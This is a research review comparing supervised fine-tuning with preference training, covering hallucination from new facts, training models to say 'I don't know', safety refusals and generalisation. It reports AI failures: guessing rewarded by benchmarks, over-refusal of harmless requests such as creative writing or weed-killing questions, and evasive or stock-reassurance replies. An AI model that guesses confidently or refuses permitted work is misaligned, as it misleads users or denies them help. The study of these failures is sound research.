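Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found out what a base model knew by asking it repeatedly. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question they made ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which comes to 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four grades:

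| Grade | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed for the grade | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed for the grade | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
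| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The "unknown" grade seems roughly accurate, although a model might know a fact that it fails to produce in 170 attempts. After fine-tuning on other questions, PaLM 2-S still got no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. For short facts at least, a developer with enough computing power can find out what a model knows.

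Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Training on a familiar question can build on useful associations the model already has between question and answer, while for an unfamiliar question the model has to form the association from a single example, repeated on each pass.

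Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data. By then the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones, and Gekhman and colleagues found that deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen, most of all where the share of unknown facts was high. A straight line fits the pattern well:

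$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% after 50 passes.

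KastanDay was therefore right that SFT can add facts, but the model lost others in the process. Accuracy also fell on relations that were absent from the training set, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0, so training a model on where places are can make it worse at answering questions about who founded a company. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known questions correctly after 50 passes, compared with 95.6% at its best checkpoint.

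A model trained only on maybe-known facts answered 43.6% of all test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on highly known facts. The model trained on maybe-known facts did much better on questions that the base model had answered inconsistently. Demonstrations can therefore affect how much of its knowledge a model can use, whereas under the superficial alignment hypothesis they would affect only style and format.

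Stopping early would avoid most of the harm in this experiment. It may work less well on a real SFT dataset, because the best stopping point can differ between tasks. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers.

### Forgetting known facts

The fall in accuracy reflects forgetting, so it doesn't directly test Schulman's argument, which is about models guessing when asked questions they could never answer. PaLM 2-S had to answer every question, and it got nearly all the unknown ones wrong both before and after training. The fall therefore comes from questions that it used to answer correctly at least some of the time.

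In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) isolated forgetting by counting a hallucination only when a model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

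The researchers also tried updating only some of the model's parameters. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and probably hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

| Parameters updated | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
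| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format and almost none of the new facts, so it forgot very little. The method worked less well in larger models. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers had to restrict training to one part of the attention layers to get the same protection against forgetting.

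A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts can use *self-distillation*. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the full dataset with an added loss term that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the copy's. The term resembles the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its SFT starting point. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the term, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points. Penalising changes in the parameters instead was much less effective.

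Real demonstrations did less damage than lists of obscure facts. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on 15,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations and tested it on facts it had known:

| Training | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Known facts answered correctly after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

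After ordinary SFT, the model scored only 2.5 points below the base model, but 7.4 points below the peak across the training runs. The two scores in each row come from different checkpoints. Even so, a small change to ordinary SFT seems to prevent most of the forgetting without preference feedback.

### Interference or a habit of guessing

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know why training on new facts makes a model lose old ones. They reasoned that if SFT teaches a habit of guessing, all unknown facts should do the same harm, but if new facts interfere with stored ones, the harm should depend on how similar the two are. To test this, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

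The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, and the random identifiers by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tested two intermediate kinds of name:

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
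| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, with two tokens randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, with one token randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity figures compare the model's internal representations of the names, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose each place $x$ has a vector $k_x$, each country $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and the memory links the two. One training step on a new place $j$ in country $a$ then changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

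$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the similarity between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has much less in common with Milan, so the same lesson barely affects it. The formula predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the size of each fall.

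This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A habit of guessing could depend on how a question looks, so a model that learned to make up answers about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not do so when asked about Milan. The experiment also tested only questions the model used to answer correctly, so it couldn't show whether the model had become more likely to guess about places it had never known.

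The results of Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, are compatible with both explanations. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a model about some of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. With less attention to the name, the model has to rely more on the rest of the question, which can fairly be described as guessing.

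The harm was greatest when every training example about one attribute, such as the university, was unknown. Accuracy on known facts about that attribute then fell by more than half after the usual three passes, so stopping early may protect a model less than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. Adding a small amount of known data near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

### Guessing at unknown facts

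Kang and colleagues tested guessing more directly. They proposed that a model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions had in its fine-tuning data. During fine-tuning, the model can't learn what connects each of those questions to its answer, but it can reduce the loss by learning which answers are common among them.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model spread its guesses evenly on unfamiliar test questions. When those answers were all B or C, the model moved towards guessing B or C. On familiar questions, it still favoured the right letter in both cases.

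The researchers then made three versions of a training set from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, as Schulman predicted. The second gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" answers but used them for familiar questions too, and the model gave that reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

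Schulman was therefore right about demonstrations whose writers don't know what the model knows. But when the researchers first checked what the model knew and used "I don't know" as the answer to questions it couldn't answer, ordinary SFT taught the model when to give that answer.

In reinforcement learning, the scoring also affected whether the model learned to guess or to decline. Kang and colleagues gave a correct answer 2 points and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model learned to guess, since a guess could never do worse. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model learned to decline. Under this second scheme, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $5p-3$ points on average, so answering scores better than declining only when $p$ is above 0.6.

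Training on preferences can even make guessing worse. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had Llama 2 7B write biographies and checked the claims in them against Wikipedia. A version of the model that could look up documents wrote more accurate biographies, which seem like ideal training data. The researchers fine-tuned on these and on the model's own unaided biographies, and also used both in DPO:

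| Training | Claims supported | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own accurate biographies over own inaccurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over own ones | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

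SFT on the more accurate biographies made the model slightly less accurate. DPO that favoured them reduced accuracy far more, presumably because it pushed the model towards details it didn't know and away from what it would have written. DPO helped when the model wrote both biographies and an automatic fact-checker chose between them. Keeping the preferred answers within what the model knew mattered more than the choice between SFT and preference training.

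### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown questions. With the original answers, the best checkpoint answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 declined, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. Many users would accept about seven fewer correct answers in exchange for 35 fewer wrong ones. Longer training also didn't lower accuracy on the answered questions, as it had with the original answers.

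In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the base model answer each training question once. They kept the correct answer in every demonstration and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They then tested the fine-tuned model on questions with no good answer, such as ones about invented concepts. On three benchmarks, the LLaMA 7B version declined 95% to 99% of these questions. After ordinary SFT, the same base model declined 18% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed it to decline.

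Those benchmarks contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Better evidence is that the model still tended to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones on a dataset it had not trained on. However, it did not always beat ordinary SFT. On unfamiliar topics in one dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked its answers slightly less well than the ordinary SFT version did. The method also relies on asking the model, after it answers, whether it is sure, which ordinary users may not think to do.

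A model can also learn to say "I don't know" in response to the wrong cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They used reinforcement learning, so training that scores a model's own answers does not guarantee that the model will learn when to decline.

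### Removing unknown facts from long answers

A typical demonstration is harder to check than a one-word answer because it may contain a dozen claims, only some of which the model knows. Researchers have tried several ways to keep such answers within the model's knowledge. For factual questions, Lin, Gao and colleagues replaced the human answer with answers from the base model. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced UNIT, which trains a model to give a helpful answer and then report its uncertainty. A variant deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

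In *PRISM* (2026), Xu, Zheng and Song kept the answers unchanged and added a penalty to the loss for high confidence in tokens that state poorly supported facts. This improved factual scores, but too large a penalty reduced general ability.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several of these methods and added their own, Recall Rewrite. It prepares each demonstration as follows:

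1. A helper model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, splits the answer into separate claims and marks the ones that require knowledge.
2. For each marked claim, the helper writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The helper judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting reply and no more than two got a contradicting one.
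6. The helper rewrites the answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

Ordinary SFT follows. The researchers applied this method to 3,468 volunteer-written demonstrations from Open Assistant. Qwen3-4B-Base knew 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge.

They then asked the fine-tuned models about 500 varied subjects (the WildHalu benchmark), requested biographies of 500 people, and checked every claim automatically. The score is the average share of supported claims per answer, with a refusal counted as 100%.

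| Training of Qwen 3 4B | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 74.4 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME's SFT method | 74.4 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT (deleting claims) | 79.4 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's finished model | 87.1 | 79.3 | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

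On these scores, SFT on 3,468 rewritten demonstrations came close to Alibaba's full training process, but refusals account for much of the gain. The Recall Rewrite model declined about half the biographies. Excluding those, its average score is about 52, compared with 34 for ordinary SFT. It also stated half as many supported claims. Alibaba's finished model declined nearly as often and still gave more than twice as much correct information.

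The reduction in false information is still large. Going by the figures, the ordinary model's biographies contained about 9,000 unsupported claims and the Recall Rewrite model's about 2,000. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

The new model also refused too often on other tests. One benchmark mixes real questions with unanswerable versions in which a noun is replaced by an invented one. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51%, but the reported precision implies that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from about 24%. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, where not knowing a fact should hardly matter.

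Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of known claims in the rewritten answers. All three training sets had 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers:

| Known share of claims that require knowledge | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.1 | 69.9 | 214 |
| 50% | 80.4 | 38.7 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.5 | 38.4 | 4 |

With the same number of refusals in training, one model refused 214 times and another 4 times. The model learned to decline biographies only when the other training answers kept to what it knew. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' result and extends it to long answers. It also suggests that partly cleaning the data may help little, since the model trained on half-known claims did almost as badly on biographies as the one trained on unknown claims.

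### How this compares with preference training

The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 3 7B at each stage of its training, which allowed Becker and colleagues to compare Recall Rewrite with preference training on the same base model:

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 75.6 | 34.7 | 9 | 4,638 |
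| Official SFT, then DPO | 76.5 | 66.3 | 200 | 5,230 |
| The same, then verifiable rewards | 78.4 | 72.4 | 229 | 4,860 |
| Ordinary SFT on Open Assistant | 75.8 | 35.2 | 3 | 5,347 |
| Recall Rewrite | 82.5 | 56.6 | 120 | 3,730 |

DPO raised the number of declined biographies from 9 to 200, yet the model stated more supported claims than before. DPO did better than Recall Rewrite on biographies, but Recall Rewrite did better on WildHalu than any official version. The official versions were trained on different and much larger datasets, so the table isn't enough to tell which method is better. Nobody has tested whether the two methods work better together.

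SFT can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance, but it does not do so reliably when the demonstrations are written without regard to what the model knows. Most of the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT, *LIMA* and the distilled models were written this way.

Fixing the problem means testing the base model and judging its replies, which is close to what Schulman wanted from reinforcement learning. Goldberg uses "RL" for any method with an external scoring function, and Recall Rewrite uses one to prepare its data. But that function scores whether the model can recall a claim, not which answer someone prefers. The helper model, gpt-5-mini, may still introduce preferences, since it decides when to refuse and how to word the answers. Each new base model also requires repeating the work, because models differ in which facts they can recall.

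### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining alone makes some false statements likely, even before a model sees any demonstrations. For example, a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, their theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction assumes that the model's probabilities match how often things are true, as pretraining encourages. A finished assistant can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know".

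Kalai and colleagues think assistants still guess because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." A developer who uses such scores to choose demonstrations or checkpoints will tend to select a model that guesses, whether or not the model had preference training.

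They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline.

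Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing. A hallucination test also has to penalise needless refusals. Under Becker and colleagues' scoring, a model that declined to write any of the 500 biographies would get a perfect score.

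## Tests on harmful requests and unfamiliar prompts

Developers can write demonstrations only for requests they have thought of, but users send many others, including harmful requests in new wording and ordinary requests with unusual rules. A model trained only on demonstrations has to infer how far each example applies.

### Learning to refuse from a few hundred examples

*LIMA*'s training data included 13 refusals, but the model still answered four of ten malicious requests unsafely. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether more refusals would help. They took 20,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, added 100 to 2,000 safe replies to harmful requests, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture. The requests came from a public set of attempts to provoke a model, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the replies, most of which were refusals.

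Without added safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores began to fall with just 100 safety examples and fell sharply with 500 to 1,000. The model's other answers did not get worse. ChatGPT preferred them to text-davinci-003's in 30.2% of comparisons without safety examples and in 34.2% with 500, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model also began to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind. If the data mostly pairs words like "kill" with refusals, a model can lower its loss by reacting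 to the word regardless of the user's purpose.

The phrasing of the requests also affected how often the model refused. The harmful requests were originally questions, and the researchers had rewritten them as instructions. When they trained on the questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. The refusals it learned from questions carried over only partly to the same kinds of request phrased as instructions.

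The refusals GPT-3.5-turbo wrote are a form of indirect preference feedback. The researchers also tested Guanaco, a model trained on Open Assistant's demonstrations, and it gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 50 malicious instructions. That is far fewer than 44, but still a poor result for a model that strangers will use. All these tests used direct requests, and the researchers expect experts to find ways around their models' refusals.

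*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes over-refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training in general, including RLHF, and not only of SFT. It cites work that traces the problem to models overgeneralising from words or topics. One possible remedy is to change the harmless examples in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) pairs the refusals with harmless requests that contain similar triggers, so that wording alone no longer predicts a refusal.

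### The two stages of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared SFT with a later stage of reinforcement learning in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They started with an assistant trained with RLHF for helpfulness only. The assistant answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of 16 written principles, and rewrote it. When asked for help stealing from a grocery store, it first gave practical advice, then in its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks.

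The assistant revised its answer to each of 182,831 harmful prompts four times. The researchers produced the SFT model by fine-tuning a base model on these revisions and on the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, the SFT model generated pairs of answers to the harmful prompts, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a single reward model on these AI preferences about harm and on human preferences about helpfulness. This second stage therefore used preference feedback, but people supplied none of the judgements about harm.

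Crowd workers then held conversations in which two models answered each message, and picked the better answer. Bai and colleagues turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system in which only the differences between scores matter. They compared four kinds of model:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | Worse than the SFT model | Better than the SFT model |
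| SFT on revised answers | Better than the base model | Better than the base model |
| RLHF with human judgements of help and harm | Better than the SFT model | Better than the SFT model |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with AI judgements of harm | Best of the four | Better than the SFT model |

SFT made the model safer, and reinforcement learning from comparisons made it safer still. But the reinforcement-learning stage used about four times as many prompts as SFT, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage. The SFT model also depended indirectly on preference feedback, because an assistant trained with RLHF had written all its demonstrations. Bai and colleagues expected that an extensively prompted base model could replace that assistant, but they did not test this.

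Preference feedback also introduced faults. Anthropic's earlier RLHF model often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers. The model trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive. But when the researchers trained it for too long, it became harsh or added stock reassurance, telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

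### Refusals after SFT and after preference training

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured how well refusals carry over to new sets of harmful prompts. They started from an SFT version of LLaMA 7B and trained it further in several ways on preference data that included safety examples. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers, and on safety it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time. These are the shares of harmful requests that each model accepted:

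| Training | Prompts like the safety data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

SFT does very poorly in the top row, but the test was unfair because the SFT model had no safety data, a setup that Janiak and colleagues acknowledge is unusual. Without an SFT model trained on a few hundred refusals, as in Bianchi and colleagues' work, we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement required preferences.

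ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) applies the ordinary SFT loss to the better answer in each pair, so it imitates safe answers directly. It also adds a term that favours the better answer over the worse one. ORPO did reasonably well on familiar prompts but accepted nearly half of the harmful requests in the DataAdvisor set, where DPO accepted 2.4%. The researchers think the SFT part of the loss may be the cause. That is plausible, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

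The best-of-16 row shows the results of sampling 16 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one that RLHF's reward model scored highest. This method worked about as well as RLHF in OpenAI's summarisation study, but here it barely helped on DataAdvisor. Only 9% of the SFT model's answers were safe. If those had been spread evenly across the prompts, 16 samples would have included at least one safe answer about 77% of the time. Acceptance fell only to 73.9%, so for most prompts, probably none of the 16 answers was safe. Reinforcement learning can gradually make a rare kind of answer common, and may also extend refusals learned on one prompt to others.

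Other measurements from 2026 give preference training a less clear advantage. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) followed five models through SFT and DPO. The figures below appear to be the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused. They leave out a fifth model, Fanar, whose DPO result is an estimate:

| Model | Harmful: start | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: DPO | Harmless: start | Harmless: SFT | Harmless: DPO |
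|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama | 79.6 | 92.8 | 96.2 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 71.1 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 9.5 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 8.3 | 18.6 | 13.7 |

The starting models already refused most harmful prompts, so they had probably received some assistant training. SFT raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts above 92% in all four models and roughly doubled the refusal rate on harmless prompts in three of them. Compared with SFT, DPO made Llama refuse more prompts of both kinds and the other three models refuse fewer of both, so no model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and accepting harmless ones.

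Preference feedback can also weaken refusals that SFT has taught. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points overall. The drop was 6.8 points when the last part of pretraining had included safety-related text. Voters on such sites presumably reward useful answers, and a model trained on their votes becomes more willing to help with everything.

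A model can also have a high refusal rate and still give muddled answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to decline questions about an image that doesn't contain the answer. In one test condition, SFT and ORPO raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, while DPO reached 89% with one model and only 31% and 40% with two others. But 31% of one SFT model's responses mixed a refusal with an answer. One DPO model did the same in 24% of its responses, so training on preference comparisons did not eliminate the problem.

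### Instructions unlike the training prompts

Most requests are harmless, and for these the concern is whether a model still answers well when the prompts are unfamiliar. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of LLaMA 7B: an SFT model, the same model with a reward model choosing the best of 16 samples, and an RLHF model. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the researchers measured the generalisation gap, which is how far a model's win rate fell from familiar to unfamiliar prompts.

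For summarisation, they trained on OpenAI's Reddit data and tested on news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both kinds of text, but the gap between results on Reddit posts and on news was about the same for each method, so RLHF did not help the models generalise better. The reward model generalised well, picking the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news.

For general instructions, the researchers used models from AlpacaFarm, a public project whose SFT demonstrations came from text-davinci-003, and tested them on two sets of unfamiliar prompts. On AlpacaEval, the easier set, the gaps were again equal for the SFT and RLHF models, although RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points. The harder set contained instructions with several steps, often building on one another. On this set, the RLHF model's performance held up much better than the SFT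 model's.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF helps most when prompts differ greatly from the training data, as they do when the public uses a chatbot. Their evidence comes mainly from one set of prompts and one small model. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which are more likely to cover every step. Still, the SFT model seems to have left parts of requests unanswered more often, which is a serious failure in an assistant.

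Later experiments by Janiak and colleagues on the same two sets of unfamiliar instructions do not settle whether RLHF handles them better than SFT. The researchers describe SFT's factual accuracy as the weakest under changed prompts, but in their detailed results, RLHF's accuracy fell more than SFT's on both sets. On AlpacaEval at a low sampling temperature, for example, the share of answers at least as factual as the reference fell by 17 points for RLHF and 14 for SFT. RLHF's advantage on new instructions may therefore depend on which quality the judge scores.

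### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each summarisation model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $O_i$ is the set of summaries for post $i$, and $D$ is a measure of how much the members of a set differ, the diversity per input is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i)$$

One choice of $D$ counts distinct sequences of words. Another is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors that represent the summaries' meanings. On both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's. The models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which is based on contradictions between summaries.

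The researchers also took one summary of each post and measured the diversity of that set. RLHF lowered this diversity too, but by much less, so the RLHF model wrote slightly more uniform text across different posts. Choosing the best of 16 SFT answers did not lower this diversity on the measures of wording and meaning, which suggests that the drop comes from the reinforcement learning and not from the reward model alone.

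Low variety is a loss for a novelist who wants ten ideas, but it may be an advantage for someone who needs a dependable answer, because asking again is less likely to produce something quite different. The answer can still be wrong, though, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Strengthening the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model lowered both quality and diversity. Changing the reward works better. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a curiosity reward and raised the diversity of Reddit summaries by 18.3% and 14.4% over ordinary RLHF in two small Llama models. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some of the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found.

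### Changing the rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a stricter test by changing the rules of a task after training. In their card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. For example, a jack, a seven, a four and a three add up to 24 under the training rule but 25 under the new one, so the model has to find another solution, such as (11 − 3) × (7 − 4).

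The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version. The researchers also changed how the image versions looked, testing on red cards after training on black ones, and on routes in other cities after training on New York.

They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT on each task, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The results under changed conditions were:

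| Task and change | Before further training | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

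The figures are the share of games solved for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation with new directions. More SFT made every result worse, and reinforcement learning improved them all. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation is so large that the model probably kept using compass directions after the prompt told it to use relative ones, and an assistant that ignores new instructions in this way is not reliable.

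In reinforcement learning, but not in SFT, an automatic checker flagged wrong answers and the model could try again. With one attempt allowed, reinforcement learning raised the score on the new card values by only 0.48 points. With ten attempts and the same amount of computation, it raised the score by 5.99 points. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT therefore came from practice at correcting mistakes.

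Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT either. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed to fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The experiment supports a moderate amount of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

The rewards in both tasks were verifiable: a program checked whether the equation made 24 or the step followed the route, without any judgment of which of two answers was better. The result compares imitating answers with learning from a model's own attempts, so it is only indirect evidence about preference feedback. A reward model trained on preferences makes errors that an arithmetic check does not. DPO differs even more from this experiment because it usually involves no sampling during training.

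### More varied demonstrations

Every demonstration in these tasks used the same rules, so the SFT model could ignore them without penalty in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* gives this as the main explanation for SFT's failure. When the instructions in the training prompts were varied, the model stopped relying on fixed wording and could handle changed instructions. With worked reasoning added to the answers, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks, while still using the ordinary SFT loss.

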